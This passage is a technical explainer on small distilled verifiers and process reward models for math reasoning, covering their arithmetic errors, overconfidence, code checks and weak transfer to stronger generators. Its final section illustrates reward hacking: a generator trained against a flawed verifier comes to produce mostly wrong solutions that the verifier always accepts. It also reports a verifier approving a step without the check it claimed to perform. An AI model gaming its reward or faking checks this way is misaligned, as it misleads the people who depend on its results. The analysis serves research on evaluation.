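On MATH-500, T1's 1-billion-parameter verifier added nothing to majority voting, and some of the errors it missed were arithmetic errors that could be detected with a calculator. Kang and colleagues tested this weakness separately. They asked two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, to judge whether the results of calculations that added and subtracted three-digit numbers were right. Each calculation had between 3 and 10 numbers. For each length, 500 results were correct and 500 were wrong by no more than 5%, so the models couldn't reject the wrong ones from their size alone.

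Both models reasoned step by step before answering. The smaller model's accuracy fell sharply as the calculations got longer, while the larger model's stayed about the same. Most of the decline disappeared when the smaller model wrote a short program for the calculation and an interpreter ran it. Neither model had been trained as a verifier, so the test measures a student's ability before distillation.

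We would expect a decline like this from a model that occasionally makes a mistake. If it gets each addition right 95% of the time, it gets the sum of three numbers right 90% of the time, but the sum of ten numbers only 63% of the time. A model that gets each addition right 99.5% of the time still gets 96% of the ten-number sums. A modest difference in reliability at each step can therefore produce a large difference in accuracy on long calculations.

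### Approving a number without checking it

Distillation doesn't remove the weakness. In one MATH-500 problem, half the value of 3x − 9 is x + 37, and the task is to find x. Multiplying both sides by 2 gives 3x − 9 = 2x + 74, so x is 83. A small model's solution has 2x + 374 instead of 2x + 74, which gives 383.

T1's generative verifier marked all four steps of this solution correct. It called the faulty step "accurate since multiplying both sides by 2 eliminates the fraction". At the last step it wrote x = 374 − 9, which is 365, not 383.

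The rationale includes a confirmation that the method is sound, but no calculation of 37 × 2. The student may well be able to multiply 37 by 2, but it has learned to write something that looks like a check without doing the calculation.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem inside four small models. The tests used short word problems that add two single-digit numbers, each in a correct version and a flawed one (such as 5 + 8 = 16). The table shows how often each model judged both versions correctly when the error was in the sum.

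| Model | Parameters | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 88% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 90% |

The best and worst models are the same size, so mathematical training mattered more here than the number of parameters.

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the parts of each network that produced the verdict by estimating how swapping internal activations between the two versions of a problem would change it. The verdict depended mainly on components in the middle layers that compare the numbers in the text. The models computed the sum mostly in later layers, after the verdict had largely formed. Feeding activations from the later layers back into earlier ones made the models much better at detecting errors.

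A check that only compares numbers with each other would probably miss an error that a solution repeats consistently. In the example above, 374 appears in one line after another, and nothing in the text contradicts it. But the models in this experiment had to give a verdict immediately, whereas a generative verifier can do the calculation first if its rationale includes that step.

### How many wrong solutions get through?

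Kang and colleagues' distilled 1-billion-parameter verifier had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.78 on MATH-500, so 38% of the solutions it accepted were wrong, and it rejected 22% of the correct ones.

Out of 1,000 solutions by the same small model, about 269 are correct and 731 are wrong. The verifier accepts 209 of the correct ones and 131 of the wrong ones. It accepts that many wrong solutions, despite a false acceptance rate of only 18%, because there are nearly three times as many wrong solutions as correct ones.

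### Overconfident scores

Khalifa and colleagues say ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1 partly because each score is the probability of a word such as "yes". After the model has written a rationale for one verdict, it assigns nearly all the probability to the matching word. Averaging over several rationales helps only a little. If eight rationales each score 0 or 1, their average can take only nine values, so many solutions will tie.

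Discriminative PRMs can be overconfident too. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) treated a PRM's score for a partial solution as the predicted chance that the generator would reach the right answer from there. They measured the actual chance by having the generator finish the solution many times. Two well-known PRMs often overestimated this chance, especially for weak generators and for problems from AIME, a difficult competition exam.

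One cause is that a PRM scores a step without information about which model will finish the solution. A strong generator might succeed 80% of the time from a given step and a weak one 10%, but the PRM gives the step the same score in both cases.

Park and colleagues point out that overconfidence need not harm best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores. But it can harm weighted best-of-N, which adds up the scores for each answer. Suppose two solutions to Tim's cable problem give the right answer, 34, and score 0.80 each, while three give 42 and score 0.50 each. The totals are 1.60 and 1.50, so 34 wins. If an overconfident verifier raises the scores to 0.90 and 0.70, the order stays the same, but the totals become 1.80 and 2.10, so 42 wins.

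Overconfidence also matters when a system uses the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, the number needed to get at least one correct solution with probability $C$ is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For a 95% chance of success with $p = 0.1$, the system needs 29 samples. If the PRM puts $p$ at 0.5, the system stops after five, and the real chance that one of them is correct is 41%.

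To correct this, Park and colleagues retrain only the PRM's output layer on the measured success rates. The new layer predicts a range instead of one number. The low end might be set so that the true success rate should exceed it nine times out of ten, and the system uses this cautious figure to choose how many samples to draw. This greatly reduced the calibration error and let the system use less computation on easy problems without losing accuracy.

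### One verdict can influence the next

A generative PRM writes each verdict with its earlier verdicts in context. Khalifa and colleagues found that once ThinkPRM had marked a step incorrect, it was more likely to mark later steps incorrect. They call this "step label interference".

The training data may contribute to it. ThinkPRM's teacher was instructed to stop at the first incorrect step, so the student was trained on few examples of a sound step after an incorrect one.

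The effect matters only when the first "incorrect" is a false alarm, because the verifier is then less likely to judge the later steps correctly. If the first "incorrect" is right, the solution has already failed. If early approval has the same influence, it would be more damaging, because the verifier would accept wrong solutions. Sampling several rationales should help with both problems, since each is generated independently of the others' verdicts.

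### Which weaknesses do large verifiers share?

Long sums are mainly a problem for the smallest models, since even an untrained 3-billion-parameter model handled them steadily. Large verifiers share most of the other weaknesses.

Khalifa and colleagues describe overconfidence as a known problem of language models in general. Their untrained 32-billion-parameter teacher was also sensitive to the wording of its prompt and sometimes gave no usable verdict.

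Large models can also reject correct solutions because of their own mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) identifies cases in which GPT-4o does this after making an error in working out its own answer. Large verifiers also struggle with subtle reasoning errors. GPT-4o, for example, has a 45% success rate at locating errors in olympiad solutions.

Writing out the checks seems to help a verifier most on harder problems, where a quick impression is least reliable. Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM, which writes out its checks, with a discriminative PRM trained from the same model. ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly on MATH-500 problems at levels 3 to 5, the harder part of the five-level scale.

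### T1's code checker

T1's remedy for arithmetic errors is to let a Python interpreter do the arithmetic. The full method has four steps:

1. The small model writes up to 64 solutions to a problem.
2. With a different adapter, the same model reads the problem and one of the solutions, and writes a short program that should print "True" if the solution is correct and "False" if not. It writes four programs for each solution.
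3. The interpreter runs the programs. If none of the four prints "True", the solution is removed.
4. The distilled generative verifier or PRM scores the remaining solutions, and weighted best-of-N picks the answer.

The student learned to write these programs from examples by GPT-4o-mini, and reducing the training data to a tenth did little harm.

For the problem with 374, the student's program solved the original equation, compared the result with 383 and printed "False". Solving the problem again, rather than looking for the faulty line, works only if the student can translate the problem into code correctly.

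The rule is lenient if it keeps a solution that any one of four programs approves. Suppose each program wrongly rejects 20% of correct solutions and wrongly approves 10% of flawed ones. If the programs make their mistakes independently, the rule removes only 0.2% of the correct solutions but keeps 34% of the flawed ones. In practice the programs will share many mistakes, so the rule will remove more correct solutions and keep fewer flawed ones than these figures suggest. A stricter rule would remove more flawed solutions but also more correct ones. For fact-checking tasks, T1 uses the strictest rule, which requires all four checks to pass.

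### What the code checker adds

Code checks improved the generative verifier's results for every model and both tests. The table shows accuracy with 64 samples per problem.

| Model and test | Distilled verifier | With code checks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, MATH-500 | 7.0% | 10.8% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH-500 | 44.6% | 47.2% | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 45.4% | 50.6% | 5.2 |
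| SmolLM2-360M, GSM8K | 31.4% | 39.9% | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 66.0% | 68.3% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 71.9% | 74.6% | 2.7 |

Adding code checks moved the Llama verifier from 0.4 points behind majority voting on MATH-500 to 4.8 points ahead. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because a second round of the same verifier without code added only 0.6 points. On MATH-500, the 1-billion-parameter verifier with code checks also did better than an 8-billion-parameter distilled verifier without them. Code checks helped the larger verifier too, but by less.

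The gain comes from fewer false acceptances, with the false acceptance rate falling from 18% to 8%. Precision rose from 0.62 to 0.77, while recall fell from 0.78 to 0.74. For the 1,000 solutions above, code checks removed 70 of the 131 wrong solutions that the verifier had accepted and 9 of the 209 correct ones.

Accuracy rose by much less than precision because removing a wrong solution helps only if it changes which answer wins. It makes no difference on a problem where the right answer was already winning, or where none of the 64 samples is correct.

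### Does the second stage matter?

Kang and colleagues also tested each stage of the Llama system separately. They used the PRM as the second stage on MATH-500 and the generative verifier on GSM8K.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| Distilled verifier only | 47.4% | 71.9% |
| Code checks only | 52.4% | 73.6% |
| Both | 53.2% | 74.6% |

They conclude that both the code checks and the distilled verifier are necessary, because code can catch a calculation error but not, for example, a misread problem. The results support this only weakly. Adding the distilled verifier to the code checks gained 0.8 points on MATH-500 (four problems) and about one point on GSM8K (13 problems).

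The generative verifier may even have lowered accuracy on MATH-500. Code checks alone scored 52.4%, while code checks followed by the generative verifier scored 50.6%. The difference of nine problems is too small to be sure, but there is no sign that the generative verifier's scores helped once the code checks had removed the most obvious errors.

Keeping the code separate from the rationale seems to have helped. Kang and colleagues compared T1 with Themis, an earlier method in which the verifier writes and runs code within its rationale. They trained the same Llama model to do this on examples from GPT-4o, a stronger teacher than GPT-4o-mini. Themis beat the distilled verifiers that had no tools, but both versions of T1 beat Themis.

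### Where code checks fail

Kang and colleagues broke down the MATH-500 results for the Llama model and its PRM by subject and difficulty. With code checks, accuracy clearly rose in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability, but fell in geometry. It also rose at levels 2 to 4 and fell at level 5, the hardest. Each group contains only some of the 500 problems, so part of these differences may be due to chance.

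There are also good reasons to expect calculation tools to catch a smaller share of errors in geometry and on hard problems. Much of the work in geometry is finding the right relationships between lengths and angles, and a program can calculate only after someone has found them. On hard problems in general, arithmetic errors make up a smaller share of mistakes. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) examined a model's mistakes in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, but planning errors were much more common with four than with three.

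Even much larger models struggle to write good checks for hard problems on the first attempt. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five commercial models on writing small sets of Python functions that predict whether an answer to an AIME problem is correct. The first versions had F1 scores between 39 and 57. The models then revised their functions over 20 rounds, using correct and incorrect answers that the functions had misjudged. This raised the scores to between 52 and 80, with GPT-5.4 improving from 39 to 80. The task differs from T1's, because one set of functions has to work for every problem. But the results suggest that writing a useful check is a separate skill, and T1's student gets no feedback of this kind on its programs.

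#### A correct solution that the code rejected

Faulty code can also remove a correct solution. One problem defines an operation on two numbers as

$$a \,\&\, b = \frac{\sqrt{ab+a}}{\sqrt{ab-b}}$$

and asks for 9 & 2. The solution correctly gives √27/√16, which simplifies to 3√3/4. The generative verifier approved it, although it also claimed that the answer matched an "expected answer" that nobody had given it. The student's program printed "False".

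Kang and colleagues explain that two symbolic expressions can be equal but have different forms. The cause seems to be simpler. The program divides 27 by 16 using ordinary Python division, which gives the decimal 1.6875, and takes the square root. It then tests whether the rounded result exactly equals 3√3/4.

To prevent this, the instructions for the teacher's programs had called for exact fractions, and for a comparison that allows a small rounding error when decimals are involved. The student used an exact fraction for the expected answer but not for the calculation.

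T1 cannot recover a solution that the code checker has removed. So if a hard problem has only one correct sample, one faulty batch of programs can remove it and lose the correct answer.

### How good are the student's programs?

Kang and colleagues also compared the student's programs with GPT-4o-mini's on the same solutions, treating the teacher's verdicts as correct. The 1-billion-parameter student had an accuracy of 77%, a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.69. The paper is inconsistent about whether "positive" means rejecting a solution or accepting it, so the precision and recall are ambiguous.

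The caption of the table says that rejection is the positive label. But the text says that the student filters out over 85% of the solutions the teacher considers incorrect, and that the low recall means it sometimes removes correct ones. Those statements fit the opposite convention. We can work out the student's error rates under each:

| | Rejection is positive (caption) | Acceptance is positive (text) |
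|---|---|---|
| Teacher's rejections that the student also rejects | 69% | 87% |
| Teacher's acceptances that the student rejects | 13% | 31% |
| Share of all solutions that the teacher accepts | 43% | 57% |

The last row slightly supports the caption. Only about 27% of the Llama model's solutions are correct, so if the test used those solutions, a teacher that accepts 43% is more plausible than one that accepts 57%. In that case, the student's main error is the more harmful kind, because it accepts 31% of the solutions that the teacher's code would reject. The improvement in precision from 0.62 to 0.77 holds either way, because it comes from a separate comparison with the correct answers.

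Larger students wrote only slightly better programs. Accuracy was 80% with 3 billion parameters and 79% with 8 billion.

### Is memory really the problem?

Kang and colleagues argue that small models verify arithmetic badly because they can't memorise enough facts, and therefore need tools. They support this with a lemma and a theorem about the toy task of judging whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below some limit M.

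According to the lemma, any learning method with close to the lowest possible error must store an amount of information about its training examples that grows at least in proportion to M³, which is roughly the number of possible combinations of a, b and c. A model with a perfect addition tool needs to store no information about those examples, according to the theorem.

The theorem is correct but not very informative, because it assumes that the model always uses the tool correctly. It doesn't cover translating a problem into code, which is where T1's checker goes wrong.

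The lemma doesn't hold as a general claim. A few lines of code that add a and b and compare the result with c would judge every case correctly without storing any training examples. The lemma's proof relies on a theorem by Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, but the theorem establishes only that some tasks require memorisation. In those tasks, the data come from many small groups with unknown patterns, and the learner sees many of the groups only once. It therefore can't tell which details of an example matter and has to store nearly all of them. Brown and colleagues point out that a learner who already knew the exact distribution could ignore the training data. The addition task lacks this difficulty because its rule is always the same.

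Even a model that memorised every sum of two numbers below 1,000 would have enough storage. There are a million such pairs, and each sum takes 11 bits, for a total of about 1.4 megabytes. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 2 gigabytes.

Much smaller networks can also learn to add without a table. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained networks of about 10 million parameters on numbers with 5 to 15 digits. Most made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Five-digit addition alone has 10 billion possible questions, and the networks were given new ones at every training step, so they must have learned a procedure. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI agent designed a network with only five parameters that added two ten-digit numbers correctly in all 10,010 tests.

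Kang and colleagues' test also supports this conclusion. Its longest sums add ten three-digit numbers, which can be chosen in more than 10²⁹ ways, so the 3-billion-parameter model can't have judged them from memory.

These specialised networks don't show that an ordinary small language model will learn a reliable procedure from general text. Quirke and colleagues cite research that found Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds by combining memorised results with rough estimates of size. Giving a small verifier a calculator is therefore still good advice, because it calculates unreliably or not at all, not because it has too little room to store the answers. The 99% score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B suggests that more mathematical training might fix part of the problem without a tool.

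Kang and colleagues describe their theory as a simplified illustration, and it fits fact-checking better than arithmetic. A model can't derive a historical date from a rule, so it has to remember the date or look it up. They tested a version of T1 that checks answers about health, economics and history against Wikipedia documents. This version generally improved on the PRM alone, but less consistently than code checks did in mathematics.

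### Code matters less for a larger student

GenPRM's 7-billion-parameter student also writes a program for each step, and Zhao and colleagues measured how much running the program helps. Without execution, the student has to judge the step from the code alone. The table shows average F1 on ProcessBench with eight judgements per step.

| Training data | What the student writes | Program not run | Program run |
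|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | Program | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Analyses and programs | Program | 61.5 | 66.5 |
| Analyses and programs | Analysis and program | 79.9 | 80.5 |

Running the program adds about five points if the student writes only code, but just 0.6 if it has already analysed the step in words. The student scores 79.3 with the analysis alone. In T1, however, the code checks contributed more than the distilled verifier.

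The student's size is one likely reason. GenPRM's student is seven times as large as T1's largest and started from a model trained in long reasoning, so it probably makes fewer mistakes that an interpreter could correct. The tests also differ, since ProcessBench requires finding the first wrong step, and many of its errors are not calculation errors, while T1 only has to remove solutions with wrong answers.

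A device may have no room for even a small verifier. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) proposes simple automatic checks of arithmetic and consistency that need no extra model. These checks work only if the generator states its intermediate claims in a form the checker can read. A line such as "2 × 37 = 374" would fail, but the solution that T1's verifier approved did not show the multiplication.

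## Does a small verifier hold up on new problems and stronger generators?

Most of the scores so far come from problems and generators much like those in the students' training data, but both can change in use. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on easy or medium problems may not judge harder ones well, and that different models write different-looking solutions to the same problem. A verifier may also have to judge proofs, which have no final answer to compare, or work outside mathematics.

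### New subjects

Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM only on mathematics, then used it to choose among answers to 86 graduate-level physics questions from GPQA-Diamond and 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. ThinkPRM beat the discriminative PRM trained on all of PRM800K by 8 points in physics and 4.5 points in programming. The physics gap appeared with 32 samples per question, where the discriminative PRM's accuracy dropped sharply.

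These tests are small. The eight-point gap is about seven physics questions, and the 4.5-point gap is nine programming problems. Suppose the two PRMs led to different results on 15 physics questions, with ThinkPRM right on 11 and the other PRM right on 4. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. ThinkPRM did better on both tests, which strengthens the evidence for an advantage, but these results don't establish how large it is.

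A plausible reason is that the starting model had already learned some physics and programming, and a generative student can use that knowledge when it writes out its checks. Training on a thousand rationales probably leaves most of that knowledge intact.

Chen and colleagues got better results from discriminative PRMs. They trained one on mathematics and another on code, and used each to select among solutions to programming problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over four programming benchmarks.

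| Generator | One sample | Majority voting | PRM trained on mathematics | PRM trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The PRM trained on mathematics did at least as well as the one trained on code. This may be partly because its labels were cleaner, since several language models had to agree on each one. Chen and colleagues also noticed that the PRM gave higher scores to responses that included a pause to rethink. Such pauses occur in both mathematics and code, so this scoring tendency would carry over even if the PRM had learned little about code.

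Both PRMs have 72 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about small verifiers. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that is also discriminative and trained on mathematics, did poorly on LiveCodeBench. Size may explain the difference, but nobody has run Chen and colleagues' comparison with a small PRM.

Transfer also depends on how far the new task is from mathematics. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests whether PRMs can judge the steps of agents that use software tools. Many general-purpose PRMs, including those trained on mathematics, struggled to exceed 55% accuracy. PRMs trained on tool use did much better, but those that used supervised fine-tuning, the usual distillation method, tended to overfit. Reinforcement learning looked more promising for unfamiliar tasks.

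### Stronger generators

In Chen and colleagues' results, the mathematical PRM's lead over majority voting shrinks from 4.6 points with the weakest generator to 1.1 with the strongest, though some of this may be because the strongest had only four samples per problem instead of eight. *Variation in Verification* studies the same effect much more systematically.

The study covers 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each model served as both generator and verifier. As generators, they wrote 64 solutions to each of 2,347 math problems, ranging from GSM8K to AIME. As verifiers, they judged up to eight solutions per problem from every generator, half of them correct where possible, and wrote out their reasoning before each verdict. None was trained specially as a verifier, so the results concern language models in general and not distilled students. The researchers also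 ran the tests on 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions about reasoning in ordinary language, with broadly similar results.

Verifiers were more likely to accept correct solutions on easy problems than on hard ones, but their rate of rejecting wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty. Verifiers often check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, which fails when they can't solve it. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct solutions contained a mistake in its own working.

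**Generator strength** mainly affected verifiers' accuracy on wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model failing only on harder problems does not explain the gap.

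**The verifier's own ability** mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where better solvers were reliably better verifiers. On hard problems, the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones levelled off at around 65%, even for the best solvers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems but differed by about 10 points as verifiers, so a model that can solve a problem may still miss a mistake in someone else's solution.

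A strong generator can make a verifier nearly useless. The formula for the limit on accuracy illustrates this for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions. If a weak generator is right 30% of the time and the verifier accepts 32% of its wrong solutions, verification can raise accuracy from 30% to 55%. If a strong generator is right 70% of the time and the verifier accepts 83% of its wrong solutions, verification can raise accuracy only to 72%.

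The study found this pattern on 181 fairly easy problems, where Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without a verifier but by only 2.5 once GPT-4o had filtered the solutions of both. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to GPT-4o as a verifier when the generator was strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard. But in those cases neither verifier added more than about 10 points.

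#### Why their errors are harder to see

A weak generator's wrong solutions often contain visible faults, such as contradictions, basic arithmetic errors or a missing answer. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look for such faults in about 99,000 wrong solutions, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, which leaves nothing for a verifier that looks for inconsistencies to find.

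Tim's cable problem shows the difference. If a solution calculates 60 − 18 as 52, the error is visible without reading the question. The solution that ends in 42 dollars has no such error, so a verifier can reject it only by checking it against the word "each" in the question.

Stronger generators are a problem for small distilled verifiers because most of these verifiers were trained on solutions from weak generators. T1's training solutions came from models with at most 1 billion parameters, and GenPRM's came from a 7-billion-parameter model. If a developer switches to a stronger generator, many of the errors the verifier learned to catch will disappear, and the remaining errors will be of a kind it has seldom seen. None of these studies trained one verifier on solutions from a weak generator and another on solutions from a strong one, then tested each on the other generator's solutions,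 so we don't know how much of the loss in accuracy better training data would prevent.

More reasoning by the verifier probably reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The researchers repeated the test with 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These models also rejected fewer wrong solutions as generators became stronger, although the decline was smaller.

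### A distilled verifier judges frontier models

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the closest test of a distilled student on strong generators, in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 80 recent olympiad problems and had three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, write step-by-step solutions. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. About four-fifths of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as proofs, where a verifier can't rely on recognising the final answer.

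One of the verifiers they tested was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the student trained with consensus filtering. The table compares its F1 for locating the first error with its ProcessBench score, which is calculated with the same formula.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge behind its labels | 61.2 | 16.4 |
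| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, R-PRM's teacher | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The 7-billion-parameter student lost more than half its score. It still beat the judge that helped label its training data, so its small size is not the main cause of the drop. The best verifier, GPT-5, scored 69.7.

The student and the general models failed in different ways. Pandit and colleagues found that weak generative verifiers mark almost every step correct. The published averages imply that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed about 98% of the correct solutions and located the error in about 1% of the flawed ones. By the same calculation, the student, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, passed 44% of the correct solutions. It rejected 82% of the flawed ones but located the error in only 26%.

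Between the two benchmarks, the problems became harder and the generators stronger. The standard also became stricter, because the experts rejected any step that lacked sufficient justification. Still, the results contain some direct evidence about generators. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also served as verifiers, and all three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, most easily.

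In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim in an olympiad proof but proved it for only a single input. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open verifiers, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

A developer could try to fix this by training the student on solutions from strong generators, but the teacher would have to find the errors in those solutions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would label nearly all the flawed ones correct, and the student would learn to do the same. As generators improve, the method therefore needs a much better teacher or human experts to label the solutions.

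Averaging several short judgements, which helped GenPRM on ProcessBench, may not help here either. Pandit and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model somewhat larger than the distilled students. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its F1 for judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9, but a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort judgements made almost no difference. They did not test ThinkPRM, GenPRM or any other distilled generative verifier.

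### Long chains of reasoning

Recent generators often write thousands of words before they answer, including false starts and corrections. A step-by-step verifier then has to work out which errors the generator later fixed. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a large model, DeepSeek-V3, summarize the reasoning as a short solution without the abandoned attempts. The verifier then looks for the first wrong step in that solution.

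OPV has 32 billion parameters, so it is not small by the standards of this field, and its training was only partly distillation. In each round, the current verifier judged each of many solutions several times, and human experts mostly annotated the solutions on which its verdicts disagreed with each other. The next version learned from rationales that located the same error as the experts, some written by OPV itself and others by larger models. Reinforcement learning on the experts' labels followed. The whole process used about 40,000 expert annotations.

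Wu and colleagues set aside about 2,200 annotated solutions as a benchmark, OPV-Bench. The table shows F1, calculated from precision and recall, for deciding whether a solution contains any error.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | OPV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.8 | 70.4 |
| OPV's starting model | 91.1 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 92.9 | 76.3 |
| OPV | 93.8 | 83.1 |

About half of the solutions in OPV-Bench are correct, so a verifier that accepted everything would score about 67. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores only three points higher. Wu and colleagues argue that ProcessBench has become too easy because its solutions come from older models that make more elementary mistakes. OPV's training added only 2.7 points on ProcessBench but 7.6 on OPV-Bench. A high ProcessBench score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can check solutions from current reasoning models.

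OPV also helped select answers from strong generators on AIME 2025. With eight samples per problem, weighting votes by OPV's verdicts beat majority voting by an average of 6.1 points for three weaker generators and 2.3 points for four stronger ones. The exam has only 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one problem. The stronger generators had less room to improve, since some already scored above 90% with majority voting.

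Checking a summary can introduce errors. Wu and colleagues used OPV to search a public training set of 674,000 mathematical solutions whose final answers had already passed a check, and it flagged 53,700. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and found real problems in 44. Two of the six false alarms happened because a poor summary had left out part of a valid argument. A summary could also leave out a faulty step, but this review could not detect that because it covered only flagged solutions.

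### Proofs without a final answer

Proof problems have no final answers to compare, so majority voting doesn't work. Neither do Monte Carlo labels, which depend on a known answer. A grader has to decide whether the whole argument holds.

The best result for a small model comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges with olympiad experience marked 5,062 proofs by six leading models as correct or incorrect. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. The table shows accuracy on 292 held-out proofs.

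| Grader | One judgement | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| Small model after training | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |

When two human judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. Only 36% of the test proofs are correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would score 64%, and the untrained model scored only slightly higher.

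With 292 proofs, the margin of error on the small model's 88.1% is almost four points either way, so the test is too small to distinguish its accuracy from GPT-5's. The comparison also gives the small model an advantage, because its training proofs came from the same collection as the test proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues report that its accuracy fell on proofs from other sources, although it stayed ahead of the untrained model.

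This grader shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to judge strong generators' proofs, at least after training on similar proofs. Because it learned only from human verdicts, it isn't evidence that distillation can teach this skill. A developer could replace the human judges with GPT-5, which agreed with them about 90% of the time, but the small model would then also learn GPT-5's mistakes.

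Access to the official solution barely changed the results. The trained model scored 83.1% with it and 83.8% without it, and GPT-5 was also unaffected. On GSM8K, by contrast, a reference solution helped Gemini 1.0 Pro write much better rationales. Knowing one valid proof may not help much in finding the gap in a different attempt.

Even an accurate yes-or-no grader can be poor at picking the best of several proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and choose one. Picking any proof it judged correct raised the success rate from 26% to about 36%, while comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47%. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found a similar gap when graders chose among 16 proofs. The proofs picked by a yes-or-no grader averaged 2.48 points out of 7, while those picked by a grader that gave marks from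 0 to 7 averaged 4.14, close to the 4.62 that human marks would have achieved. The 8-billion-parameter grader was trained only to judge whether a proof is correct, and how well it would rank proofs is unknown.

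## What happens when another model is trained against a small verifier?

A verifier faces a harder test when it provides the reward in reinforcement learning than when it ranks solutions. In best-of-N, the verifier's mistakes don't change the generator, so a rare kind of false acceptance stays rare. In training, each false acceptance makes the generator more likely to produce similar wrong solutions, so the verifier has to score more of them.

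### How a rare mistake becomes common

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator writes a group of solutions to one problem, the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and solution $i$ gets an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

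Suppose a generator writes eight solutions to Tim's cable problem. The verifier accepts two that end in the correct answer, 34, and one that ends in 42, which is wrong. It rejects the other five. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so training reinforces each accepted solution, including the wrong one, with a weight of +1.29 and discourages each rejected one with a weight of −0.77.

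Suppose the generator is trained against the verifier over repeated rounds and produces three kinds of solutions. At the start, 30% are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of those. Another 69% are ordinary wrong solutions, and it accepts 20% of those. The last 1% are wrong but share some feature that makes the verifier always accept them. Each round of training scales the share of each kind in proportion to how often the verifier accepts it.

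| Round | Average reward | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Wrong but always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| 2 | 74% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 82% | 91% | under 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 85% | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| 20 | 95% | 26% | 0% | 74% |
| 30 | 99% | 4% | 0% | 96% |

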